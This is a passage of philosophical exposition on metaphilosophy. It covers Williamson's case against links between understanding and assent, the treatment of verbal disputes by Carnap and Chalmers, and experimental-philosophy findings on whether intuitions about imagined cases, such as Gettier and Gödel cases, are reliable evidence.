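Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes that there are no foxes and that a conspiracy has faked the evidence for them. He therefore rejects "Every vixen is a female fox", and even "Every vixen is a vixen". Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. He thinks that some distant ancestors of foxes were borderline vixens, so he doesn't assent to either sentence. Both men use "every" and "vixen" competently in ordinary conversation. Their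 logical theories may be bad, but that doesn't mean they don't understand English. If they understand the sentences and don't assent to them, the supposed link between understanding and assent fails. Williamson thinks that a better example wouldn't help, because a speaker can make up for an odd opinion on one point by being normal on others.

This is a strong argument against anyone who treats disagreement as proof of misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that understanding never helps to justify a belief. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* notes that Williamson's target is the claim that understanding always brings assent. Eklund, in *Intuitions, Conceptual Engineering, and Conceptual Fixed Points*, accepts that someone may lack an intuition and still have the concept, but holds that the way people use a word determines what it means. Peter can reject "Every vixen is a female fox" and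 still mean what everyone else means, but if a whole population applied "vixen" to male badgers, the word would mean something else there.

Thought experiments need no special faculty either, on Williamson's view. He treats Gettier's argument as a piece of reasoning about what would be so in a certain situation:

1. Someone could be in Smith's situation.
2. If someone were, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
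3. So there could be justified true belief without knowledge.

People often make judgements like the second step. A cook may judge that the milk would have gone off if she had left it out overnight. Experience has trained her ability to judge this, though she may not remember any observation that supports her judgement. That is why Williamson finds the distinction between a priori and a posteriori unhelpful here. But people can find out when they judge such things badly, because someone sometimes does leave the milk out. Nobody ever comes across a zombie, so a record of good judgements about milk is only weak evidence that people judge zombies well.

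Judgements about cases then serve as data for theories. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), Williamson describes philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, that uses abductive as well as deductive methods. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means accepting the theory that best explains what we know. Williamson thinks philosophers already do this to some extent. According to PhilEvents' *Williamson on Abductive Philosophy* (2017), he also thinks they should do it more systematically.

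### Reason without observation

Rationalists such as Bealer think that this leaves out intuition, a source of evidence that everyone uses. Kornblith sets out Bealer's argument before answering it. Empiricists hold that a person's evidence consists of experiences and observations, yet they treat an intuition as evidence when they reject a definition of knowledge because of Gettier's cases. If they stopped using intuitions as evidence, Bealer argues, they would have to give up philosophy and most other reasoning, because following a rule of inference also depends on intuition. Laurence BonJour, who argues along similar lines, calls the rejection of all a priori justification "intellectual suicide".

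Kornblith replies that the argument depends on the assumption that intuitions are a priori. If they are more like the collector's first judgements about her rocks, an empiricist can use them without inconsistency. He also thinks a rule of inference is legitimate if it reliably leads to true beliefs, and that psychologists can help find out which rules do. This works well for habits such as generalising from a few examples, but less well for basic logic, since any study of whether logic is reliable would have to use logic. Papineau himself is inclined to regard basic logic as a priori. But someone can accept this without accepting that intuitions about souls or objective wrongness are equally trustworthy.

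Huemer defends a broader principle, phenomenal conservatism. If something seems true to a person, and she has no particular grounds for doubt, then she has some justification for believing it. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an online essay that defends moral realism, gives his argument that critics of intuition defeat themselves:

1. A critic offers an argument against relying on how things seem.
2. People will accept it only if its premises seem true to them on reflection.
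3. So anyone who accepts it is relying on how things seem.

The argument works against someone who rejects every appearance, but few naturalists do. We use our eyes to discover that straight sticks look bent in water, and that discovery doesn't require us to stop trusting them altogether. A naturalist can similarly use observation and ordinary reasoning to argue that intuitions about strange cases are unreliable. The second step also fails to distinguish what leads a person to a belief from what supports it. A juror won't convict unless the case seems strong to her, but her evidence is the fingerprints, not how strong the case seems.

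Peter Markie objects to Huemer's principle with the case of a man who looks at a walnut tree and to whom it seems, for no reason, that someone planted it on April 24, 1914. The principle implies that he has some justification for believing this. Huemer accepts the result, but replies that any normal person knows that people can't tell a planting date by looking, and so has grounds for doubt. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the principle much less useful to a moral realist. An error theorist disputes that people can detect objective wrongness by reflection, so the realist needs some reason to think that they can.

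Eklund offers a way to tell which intuitions can be defended like this. If the members of another community say that XYZ on another planet would be water, they probably use "water" slightly differently from us, and then each community's intuition is true of what it means by the word. If they say instead that it isn't wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, Eklund thinks that they mean the same by "wrong" as we do and disagree with us. If so, somebody is mistaken, and understanding the word "wrong" doesn't guarantee that we are right. Jackson's account of moral words might make this case more like the case of water. Without something like it, rationalists in ethics still have to explain why their intuitions are reliable.

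### Why a factual question can resist testing

A question can have a definite answer that nobody can discover. Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he died, and we'll never know which, because the evidence is lost. Different obstacles make it hard to find out whether pain is physical or whether cruelty is objectively wrong.

Rival theories may predict the same data, as physicalism and epiphenomenalism do. Philosophers sometimes design a theory to match a rival's predictions, so no future observation will favour one over the other. This also happens in physics, where some interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions about every experiment anyone can perform.

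It may also be impossible to vary the factor that researchers need to test. To test a drug, researchers give it to some patients and not to others. To test whether brain activity is enough for pain, or produces it only because of an extra law of nature, they would have to keep the brain the same and remove the law. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but they can compare stars of different sizes and ages. Researchers can't make a similar comparison with a law that holds everywhere, because it doesn't vary. Moral properties raise a similar difficulty. Most realists think that two acts can't differ in wrongness unless they also differ in some ordinary way, such as how much harm they do, so nobody will find two acts that differ only in wrongness. Some non-naturalists therefore say that realism was never meant to predict observations.

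Sometimes only one person can observe the result of an experiment. If a light flashes and a volunteer says that she saw nothing, she may have had no experience, or a brief one that she couldn't report. In Papineau's discussion of measurement, if we believe that thermometers measure temperature, we must expect mercury and alcohol thermometers to agree, and we can check whether they do. Researchers can likewise compare a volunteer's reports with her eye movements or brain activity, but they usually trust those measures because they match reports in other cases. Researchers disagree about how far better experiments can overcome this reliance on reports, and about whether the results so far favour physicalism.

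### When simplicity counts as evidence

When data can't decide between theories, Quine and Williamson would both look to theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Calling this inference to the best explanation can be misleading. Suppose the lights go out. One theory is that a fuse blew. Another is that a cat, a burglar and a lightning strike each cut a different wire. The second theory, if true, would explain the darkness perfectly well. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, argues that theoretical virtues in general don't show how well a theory would explain things if it were true. If we should prefer the fuse theory, it must be because it is more likely to be true, and that claim needs its own justification. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to use simplicity at all.

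One good justification is that simple theories often take greater risks. Suppose two measurements fix a straight line, and a third could take any of ten values. The theory that the relationship is a straight line allows only one of them. A theory that allows any sort of curve might make all ten equally likely. If the third measurement falls on the line, the likelihood ratio is:

P(*E* | line) / P(*E* | curve) = 1 / 0.1 = 10

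The odds of the simpler theory rise tenfold. Dualism as a whole is like the theory of the curve, since it allows but doesn't require non-physical causes in the brain. Evidence against such causes therefore supports physicalism over dualism as a whole, though not over epiphenomenalism.

Physicalism claims both that there are brain states and that there is nothing non-physical. The second claim needs support as much as epiphenomenalism's claim that there are non-physical feelings. Because P(*A* & *B*) can never exceed P(*A*), "There are brain states" is at least as probable as "There are brain states and non-physical feelings". But this does not show that physicalism is more probable than epiphenomenalism, because physicalism also adds a claim to "There are brain states".

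A record of success in similar cases can provide evidence for a theory of the mind. Biologists once thought that living things needed a special vital force, but chemistry turned out to be enough. Scientists once explained heat by a special fluid and later gave up that idea. A physicalist can argue that the idea of non-physical feelings will probably be given up too. This record is evidence because it could have been different, but its weight depends on how much pain resembles life and heat. Chalmers and other dualists think that pain differs from them in exactly the respect that matters. Fit with other knowledge can also be evidence when observation supports that knowledge. If a theory of the mind conflicts with well-tested physics, the evidence for that physics counts against the theory.

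Metaethics has no comparable record. Philosophers have never found out which theory about the status of morality is true, so they can't check whether simpler theories tend to be true. Error theorists say that their view is simpler because it does without moral properties. Realists say that theirs is more conservative because it lets us keep the belief that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Quine mentioned both simplicity and conservatism but gave no rule for weighing them against each other. Unless someone can show that one is a better guide to truth in ethics than the other, preferring either is largely a matter of taste.

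## The view that many of the disputes are verbal or confused

When philosophers can't decide between two theories, some may conclude that the answer is hidden, while others suspect that there is nothing to decide. William James gave the classic illustration. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so distinguishing the two meanings ends the dispute. Perhaps many disputes about minds and morals are also only about words, in which case neither analysis nor evidence could settle them.

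### Questions inside and outside a framework

Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) gave this suspicion a general form. To talk about numbers, people need new expressions and rules for using them, which Carnap called a linguistic framework. Within it they can ask internal questions, such as whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and answer them by following the rules. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is also an internal question, but the rules for talking about physical things require observation to answer it. As an internal question, "Are there numbers?" is trivial, because five is a number. Carnap therefore thought that philosophers who argue about it at length must be asking whether the whole system of numbers is real, which he called an external question.

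Carnap thought that external questions, as philosophers ask them, have no true or false answers. On whether numbers exist, for example, he could think of no possible evidence that a believer and an opponent would both regard as relevant. They can sensibly discuss only whether to use the language of numbers, which is a practical choice. Experience may influence such choices. If a ball really moved out of a sealed box at a seance, physicists might do well to describe space with four coordinates instead of three. But Carnap held that the usefulness of a language only makes it advisable to use, and is not evidence that the things it describes are real.

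If he was right, a physicalist who appeals to simplicity gives us a reason to adopt a way of speaking, but no reason to think that epiphenomenalism is false. One could extend his view to ethics. People who already talk about right and wrong can ask whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, but asking whether there are really moral facts would be asking whether to talk that way at all.

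Carnap did not require that anyone be able to get the evidence. The question of how many hairs Caesar had on his head passes his test, because everyone agrees that a count would have settled it. But if both sides must accept the evidence, someone who rejected every photograph and measurement of the Earth could turn its shape into a pseudo-question, and it isn't one. Carnap could answer that this person is breaking the rules for talking about physical things. That answer depends on a clear line between the rules of a language and claims made in it, and Quine denied that there was one. Many philosophers think that Quine refuted Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions, though Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that its central points survive.

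### Banning the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers counts a particular dispute between particular people as verbal if it arises wholly because they disagree about what some word means. A dispute can be verbal even if one of them is right about the word. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false while believing it was true, but disagree about whether she lied. The one who says she lied is mistaken about the word "lie", but they agree about what Sue did.

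The test has three steps:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties really disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about. It doesn't count if it matters only because it bears on what the banned word means.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was verbal, unless they have run out of words in which to state it.

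If two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer, they can usually stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else except how to use the word "planet".

Some disputes about free will may be verbal and others substantive. Compatibilists say that people could have free will even if earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything they did, and incompatibilists deny it. Chalmers suggests replacing "free will" with two new words, one for each side's definition. Freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If one side thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other doesn't, they have a real disagreement. But both may think, for example,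 that people whose actions were fixed in this way would be responsible enough to deserve some blame but not punishment for its own sake. If they agree about responsibility, they disagree only about the words "free will". Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may really have disagreed about responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have differed only about the term.

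A question for scientists may also remain. In *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, Balaguer separates the question of what free will is from the question of which kinds of freedom people have. He compares the first to a dispute about whether a newly discovered object beyond Pluto counts as a planet. Linguists could settle that dispute by studying how people use "planet", but they would learn nothing about the solar system. Campbell (2010), in *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem*, reviews a book in which Balaguer argues that which kinds of freedom people have depends largely on what happens when they feel torn. A woman may have good reasons to take a job abroad and good reasons to stay, have no view about which are stronger, and just choose. Whether anything determines her choice is a question about nerve cells, and Balaguer thinks there is no good reason yet to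 believe either answer. Campbell doubts that an undetermined choice would give her more control. If she could make the same choice a hundred times, always choosing the same way would look like compulsion, while going each way half the time would look like luck.

Balaguer treats moral responsibility the same way as free will. We could define one kind of responsibility that requires only the ability to do what one wants, and another that requires undetermined choices. He thinks that if we knew which kinds people had, we would have nothing left to learn about people, only about what "moral responsibility" means. By contrast, in Brown and Papineau's *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, Papineau would replace the question about free will with whether to blame and punish people whose choices obey physical laws, and both count that question as real. They seem to be right. A judge who knew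 which kinds of freedom and responsibility a defendant had would still have to decide whether to send him to prison, and she couldn't settle that by studying ordinary English.

### Morality and consciousness

Some of the dispute about moral realism disappears when philosophers stop using the term "moral realism", because they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some count anyone who thinks that some moral claims are true as a realist, and survey respondents also interpret the term in different ways. But some disagreement remains without the term. For example, a robust realist can still say that torture for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, and an error theorist can still deny this.

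The dispute between an error theorist and an analytic naturalist about whether "rightness" names anything may be verbal. If they agree about what properties acts have, they may disagree only about how closely a property must fit the platitudes about rightness to be called "rightness". Brown and Papineau include "morality" among the words whose meaning leaves such matters open. A non-naturalist has a more than verbal disagreement with both the error theorist and the naturalist, because she believes there are facts beyond the natural ones.

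The test runs into trouble if we ban "wrong", "right" and "ought" as well. Chalmers applies this ban to a dispute between a Kantian, who thinks the right acts are those that meet a certain condition about duty, and a consequentialist, who thinks they are those with certain consequences. The two may agree about which acts meet each condition and still disagree about which acts people ought to do. Chalmers thinks they can't state this disagreement without moral words because it involves a concept so basic that no simpler terms could clarify it. He calls such concepts bedrock, and he doesn't conclude that the dispute is verbal. Some moral subjectivists would call it verbal, because they think each party is talking about his own preferences.

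Disputes about how to define "physicalism" mostly disappear once each definition has its own name. Some philosophers use the word for the view that a finished physics would cover everything, even if that physics included mental properties. Others add that the physics must not include mental properties. Chalmers finds it hard to identify anything about the world on which the two groups would still disagree.

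Brown and Papineau diagnose a quarrel among physicalists in a similar way. Illusionists say that consciousness doesn't exist, because it would have to be non-physical, while other physicalists say that it exists and is physical. Brown and Papineau compare this with two cases from the history of science. When physicists learned that heat was not a fluid, they concluded that there was no caloric. When astronomers learned that no celestial spheres carried the stars round the Earth, they went on believing in stars. Brown and Papineau think that scientists could have drawn the opposite conclusion in both cases, because nobody had needed to decide whether the beliefs they gave up were part of what "caloric" and "star" meant. Similarly, nobody needed to decide whether "conscious" meant something non-physical when almost everyone thought that conscious states were non-physical.

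Physicalists and dualists can still disagree without using the word "conscious", for example about whether a perfect physical duplicate of a person would be a duplicate in every respect, or whether Mary learns about a new feature of the world when she first sees red.

A dispute about whether mice are conscious is harder to restate. Two people who agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do may disagree about whether there is "something it is like" to be a mouse, but that only rewords the question. Chalmers again thinks the dispute is bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. If Chalmers is right, illusionists and other physicalists may also disagree about more than a word, since they may share a basic concept of consciousness and disagree about whether anything falls under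 it.

### What analysing a word can settle

Chalmers concludes in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy* that analysing particular expressions can settle verbal disputes but does little to settle others. Suppose a compatibilist proves that "free will" means the ability to do what one wants. An incompatibilist can then agree that people have free will but say that responsibility requires something else. To change her view of responsibility, the compatibilist needs a further premise connecting it with free will, and she can now reject that premise. The epiphenomenalist answered Lewis about "pain" in the same way.

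Chalmers still thinks conceptual analysis is possible, as he and Jackson argued, but he thinks it matters less than philosophers have supposed. He would ask what we want knowledge to explain and what could explain it, rather than "What is knowledge?" Several things might each explain part of it, and it wouldn't matter much which one we called knowledge. He gives the same advice to Kornblith, who said he was studying knowledge itself and not the concept. There are exceptions. Whether a method of interrogation counts as torture can matter a great deal in politics, and mathematicians who clarified the concept of a limit learned something about mathematics.

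Chalmers also makes an exception for bedrock concepts, which may include consciousness, the moral "ought" and existence. So the test removes many disputes around the central questions of the two fields but may not remove the questions themselves. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts. If philosophers keep using a concept to analyse others but can't analyse it, that is some evidence that it is bedrock, though they may simply have missed the right analysis. Other philosophers may deny that there are any bedrock concepts and think of concepts as a web in which none is more basic than the rest. Chalmers has no conclusive argument against this view. So when the parties can't restate their dispute in other terms, the test can't show whether it is substantive or verbal.

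### Declining to build a theory

Some moral realists, known as quietists, think they can defend objective moral truths without a theory of what those truths are made of. Wodak (2016), in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, names Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon as the leading examples. *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?* contrasts Scanlon, who makes questions of existence relative to a subject matter, with philosophers who think "exists" means the same everywhere. On a view like Scanlon's, moral reasoning can settle whether there are reasons to keep promises, much as mathematical reasoning settles whether there are large primes.

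Quietism has some appeal. Mathematicians didn't wait for philosophers to explain what numbers are, and most people are surer that torturing a child for fun is wrong than they are of any theory about the nature of wrongness. But Wodak objects that if quietism were true, we could create reasons just by adopting new standards. Suppose some people adopt standards on which everyone has a reason to count blades of grass. If a subject's own standards are enough to make its claims true, then everyone would seem to have that reason. A quietist can reply that our standards are the correct ones, but then he has to explain what makes them correct, which requires the sort of theory he hoped to do without.

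P. M. S. Hacker, who follows Wittgenstein, goes further and denies that philosophers add to human knowledge. According to Olsen (2014), in *Philosophical Theory-Construction and the Self-Image of Philosophy*, Hacker points out that more than two thousand years of discussion have produced no agreed body of philosophical truths. He thinks philosophers should clear up confusions by stating truths about concepts that are obvious once stated. Olsen replies that philosophers have learned which theories fail, and that they disagree partly because they keep inventing rivals to successful theories in order to test them. The lack of agreement is also a problem for Hacker's own view, because if these truths are obvious once stated, it is odd that stating them has ended so few disputes.

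### Agreeing on the words and still disagreeing

People who agree on every definition can still make different predictions, as interactionists and physicalists do about nerve cells. They may also disagree about what someone will feel. Suppose a drug will paralyse a patient during an operation and erase her memory of it. Two doctors agree about everything her brain will do and that she will report nothing afterwards, but only one of them thinks she will be in agony. The patient would hardly regard this as a dispute about a word. Dennett could say that if the doctors agreed about everything her brain would do, they would have nothing left to disagree about. That may be true, but it follows from a theory of consciousness that he would have to defend.

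Agreeing on definitions doesn't settle what to do. Two voters may agree about what caged hens feel and what "wrong" means, and still vote differently on whether to ban the cages. Their disagreement is real, but it needn't be about an objective fact. Expressivists would say it is a conflict of attitudes.

The dispute about moral realism is harder to defend in this way, because a non-naturalist and an error theorist may expect all the same events and oppose all the same cruelties. They can state their disagreement, but they have not yet agreed on anything that would count as evidence.

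## Whether judgements about imagined cases are good evidence

Jackson and Williamson disagree about what philosophers study, but both treat judgements about imagined cases as evidence, which is a problem for both if such judgements are often wrong. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have tested these judgements by asking large numbers of people about the cases. They rarely have an independent way to check the answers, so they look for signs of error. If people's answers depend on where they grew up or which case they read first, some answers must be wrong, unless people understand the question differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* calls this use of experiments "negative" because it challenges a method and doesn't try to find out what knowledge or free will is.

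### Who knows what Jill drives

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave short stories to students at Rutgers University. In one, Jill has driven a Buick for years, so her friend Bob thinks she drives an American car. Bob doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob has real knowledge that Jill's car is American or merely a belief. The standard answer among philosophers since Gettier is that he only believes it.

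| Students | Really knows | Only believes | Share saying he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| East Asian | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| South Asian | 14 | 9 | 61% |

In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always judges the temperature correctly, though he has no idea that this has happened. Of 189 Western students, 61 said that Charles knows the temperature, compared with 3 of 25 East Asian students. The gap shrank when scientists sent by the elders of the community did the rewiring, and seemed to reverse when a meteor changed everyone on an island in the same way. But only ten Western students read the island story, which is too few to tell whether the gap really reversed. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that East Asian students cared more about whether a way of forming beliefs belonged to a community.

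The p-values in the paper's appendix are also too low, which makes chance look like a less likely explanation than it was. A p-value should give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups don't really differ. The appendix gives the probability of exactly the observed counts, which is smaller. When recalculated from the same counts, the p-value for the Buick difference between Western and East Asian students is about 0.01 instead of 0.006. For a story about a man who sees a zebra at the zoo, the p-value for the difference between Western and South Asian students rises from 0.05 to about 0.13, which researchers wouldn't normally count as evidence of a difference.

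Later researchers mostly failed to find these differences. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021) lists the failures. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan retested the Buick story and found no cultural difference, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost found none for the Buick, temperature or zebra stories. Machery, a frequent collaborator of Stich's, led a study of two Gettier cases in four cultures, and people in all four tended to say that the character lacked knowledge. He and 46 co-authors then found much the same among 2,230 people in 23 countries. So the best-known evidence that Gettier's verdict is peculiar to the West has not been replicated.

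### Whom John is talking about

Experiments on names had a more complicated outcome. Descriptivists hold that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Kripke argued that it refers to the person at the start of the chain of use through which speakers acquired it. In his example, John has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem. Suppose that a man called Schmidt really proved it, and that Gödel stole the manuscript. Descriptivism implies that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought John is talking about the man who stole the manuscript, and most philosophers agree.

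In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich put this question to students at Rutgers and at the University of Hong Kong. The American students chose the thief a little more than half the time, and the Hong Kong students about a third of the time. Other researchers repeated the experiment with varying results. Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues combined these results in a meta-analysis, *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (2020). Knobe calculates from their data that, across all the stories researchers have tried, 56 per cent of answers from Western participants agree with Kripke's theory, compared with 45 per cent from Asian participants. For some of the stories, the Asian participants' answers agree with Kripke's theory more often.

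The difference between cultures is therefore real but small, and the disagreement within each culture is much larger. If a question has two possible answers and only one is right, the share of people who are right can't exceed the share who chose the more popular answer. For the Western participants that limit is 56 per cent, not much better than chance. It would be odd if nearly half of all speakers were wrong about whom they refer to when they use a name.

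One explanation is that the question is ambiguous, since it could be about whom John has in mind or whom the name stands for in his language. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, avoided this problem by getting people to use the names instead of asking for their opinions about reference. People used the names as Kripke's theory predicts, and Devitt and Porot conclude that their results count decisively against the classical description theories. How people use a name is better evidence of what it refers to than their intuitions are, because reference depends on use. The same method couldn't show whether pain is physical, because that doesn't depend on how people use the word "pain".

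### Which findings hold up

Despite the early failures, experimental philosophy has a fairly good replication record. For *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues organised 20 teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. The median number of participants was 183, against 85 in the originals. The teams judged 31 of the 40 replications successful. On a stricter test, which counted a replication as failed if its effect was clearly smaller than the original one, 24 of 34 succeeded. In an earlier, similar project in psychology, between 36 and 47 per cent of replications succeeded.

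The success rate depended heavily on what the original researchers had compared. When they had changed the story's content, 28 of 31 findings held up, but only one in four did when they had kept the story the same and varied the circumstances in which people read it, or compared different groups of people. Knobe's best-known experiment changed the story's content. In it, a company's boss starts a programme knowing that it will affect the environment, and doesn't care. People are much more likely to say that he affected the environment intentionally if the programme harms it than if it helps.

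Each of those last two categories contained only four studies, and in one of the failed replications the new team found a group difference that the original researchers had not. Still, findings of these two kinds replicated least often, and they most directly challenge the use of judgements about cases as evidence.

Even when a finding replicates, the effect can be much weaker than it first appeared. In one experiment, people were asked whether someone was responsible for an action that earlier causes had determined. Changing the story to arouse stronger emotions raised the share who said yes from 23 to 64 per cent. A later analysis of several replications confirmed the effect, but emotion explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

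### Stable but divided

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, Knobe cited 30 studies as evidence that intuitions differ little between groups. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that report differences by culture, gender, age, personality and other characteristics.

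The list is long, but it doesn't give the size of the differences. It includes a paper with "No cross-cultural differences" in its title, in which Kim and Yuan failed to replicate the Buick result, and a study of 8,778 people that described moral intuitions as "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion. If a sample of that size divides evenly into two groups, a gap of little more than two percentage points is enough for statistical significance. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replied that two groups can differ significantly and still show strikingly similar patterns. For example, four-year-olds hear that Andy brings home a frog, knowing how it will make his friend Janine feel and not caring. They more often say that he affected her intentionally if the frog upsets her than if it makes her happy. The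 same pattern appeared among the adults who judged the boss.

Knobe seems to be right that differences between cultures are mostly modest, but judgements that are stable across cultures can still be wrong. In a large cross-cultural study of free will, 47 per cent of participants gave the compatibilist answer and 53 per cent the incompatibilist one. Knobe found no significant difference between regions. If the question has one right answer, about half of the participants were wrong, wherever they lived.

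People also hold sets of intuitions that can't all be true. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of two people who behave identically, though only one causes harm. It seems that the one who causes harm deserves a lot of blame, that the other deserves little, and that luck alone can't change how much blame someone deserves. At least one of these intuitions must be false, even if everyone finds all three convincing. People everywhere can share a mistaken impression, such as that the moon is bigger near the horizon.

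### Do philosophers judge better?

Stich and Machery's most telling evidence comes from two studies in which Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman asked North American academics and members of the public whether characters in stories had knowledge. The philosophers, 75 in the first study and 129 in the second, answered very differently from other academics, whose answers were closer to the public's. Many philosophers had also found it intuitive that whether someone counts as knowing something depends on how much is at stake if she is wrong. David Rose and colleagues looked for this intuition in 3,530 people across 19 countries and found almost no sign of it.

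Philosophers could reply that they are the experts, and that physicists don't give up a theory because the public misjudges how a gyroscope will behave. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stich point out that this reply, known as the expertise defence, requires philosophers' intuitions to be better than other people's as well as different, which means less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. Starmans and Friedman suggest another explanation for the difference, that studying philosophy creates an "echo chamber". Weinberg and colleagues had likewise suspected that philosophy courses either teach students the standard intuitions or drive away those who don't share them.

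In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested the defence directly. They asked professional philosophers and other academics about trolley cases, in which someone can save several people by causing one death, and varied the order of the cases. They also asked them to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble in response to a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. People tend to choose the certain result when told that it means 200 people will be saved, but tend to prefer the gamble when told that it means 400 people will die, although the outcome is the same.

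The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as the other academics'. Making the philosophers wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues, or a settled opinion about them beforehand, were no less affected. In an earlier experiment with similar results, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order of the cases influenced which general moral principles philosophers later endorsed. This is worrying because philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct their reactions to cases.

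Personality also influences judgements about free will. Extraverted people are more inclined towards compatibilism, and *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that verified expertise in the free will debate did not remove this influence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, says that later studies have confirmed the order effects. When Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and members of the public for five well-known biases, the ethicists also showed some of them, but in some cases had a slight advantage.

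None of these experiments reproduces the way philosophers normally work, which is to publish arguments and answer objections, sometimes for decades. A colleague can put the two descriptions of the disease side by side, and anyone who then sees that saving 200 of the 600 means letting 400 die will realise that she should give the same answer to both. This removes an inconsistency but doesn't tell her which answer is right. Weinberg and colleagues discussed a similar reply, that intuitions might converge after long discussion. They answered that nobody had shown this, and that the result might depend on which examples people happened to discuss first. There is still little evidence either way. Philosophers also have few checks like the gyroscope measurements that can show physicists they are wrong, and mostly learn only that other philosophers disagree.

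### Machery's case for giving up the method

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery used such experiments to argue that philosophers should largely stop relying on judgements about cases. His main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. For most of the cases that researchers have tested, people's judgements vary with things that have no bearing on the right answer, such as their background or the way someone presents the case.
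2. Judgements that vary in this way are unreliable.
3. The tested cases are typical of those that philosophers use.
4. So judgements about philosophers' cases are mostly unreliable.
5. People shouldn't rely on unreliable judgements.
6. Philosophers have no other good way to find out what is possible or necessary in the matters they use these cases to study.
7. So they should give up questions whose answers depend on such knowledge.

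The first premise looks weaker than it did, because several of the best-known differences between groups have shrunk or disappeared. The order and framing effects support it better, but most of the evidence from philosophers concerns moral dilemmas in which strong considerations conflict, such as whether to push a man off a bridge. People who waver about such dilemmas are still sure that it is wrong to torture a child for fun.

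Even where judgements vary, the second premise holds only if the variation is large. If 80 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of another give the right answer, both groups are fairly reliable. The premise also requires that both groups mean the same thing by "knowledge". Machery has a separate argument for groups that don't, in which he asks why we should care about what our word refers to when we could have used a different one.

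To support the third premise, Machery says that philosophers' cases tend to be hard to judge because they describe unusual situations, separate things that normally go together, and surround the question with a distracting story. That doesn't explain why people in so many countries agree about Gettier cases, which have some of the same features. But it describes the zombie case well, since that case takes away consciousness while keeping everything that normally goes with it.

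The fifth premise is too strong. Suppose that people say "yes" 60 per cent of the time when the right answer is yes, and 40 per cent of the time when it is no. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so one such judgement is weak evidence but not worthless. Philosophers have no way to find out whether the figure for judgements about zombies is 50, 60 or 90 per cent.

If the sixth premise is true, philosophers lose only the arguments that depend on a judgement about what is possible or necessary, such as the argument against physicalism from the possibility of zombies. They would keep the causal argument for physicalism, at least as an argument that mental events in our world are physical, because its main premise is about what causes nerve cells to fire.

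### Arguments instead of intuitions

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), say that philosophers rarely use intuitions as evidence, contrary to what the whole debate assumes. Cappelen went through well-known thought experiments, including trolley cases and zombies, and found that the philosophers who devised them usually give reasons for their verdicts and don't treat those verdicts as beyond question. If so, a survey of people's immediate reactions is as irrelevant as a survey of the public's guesses about a theorem.

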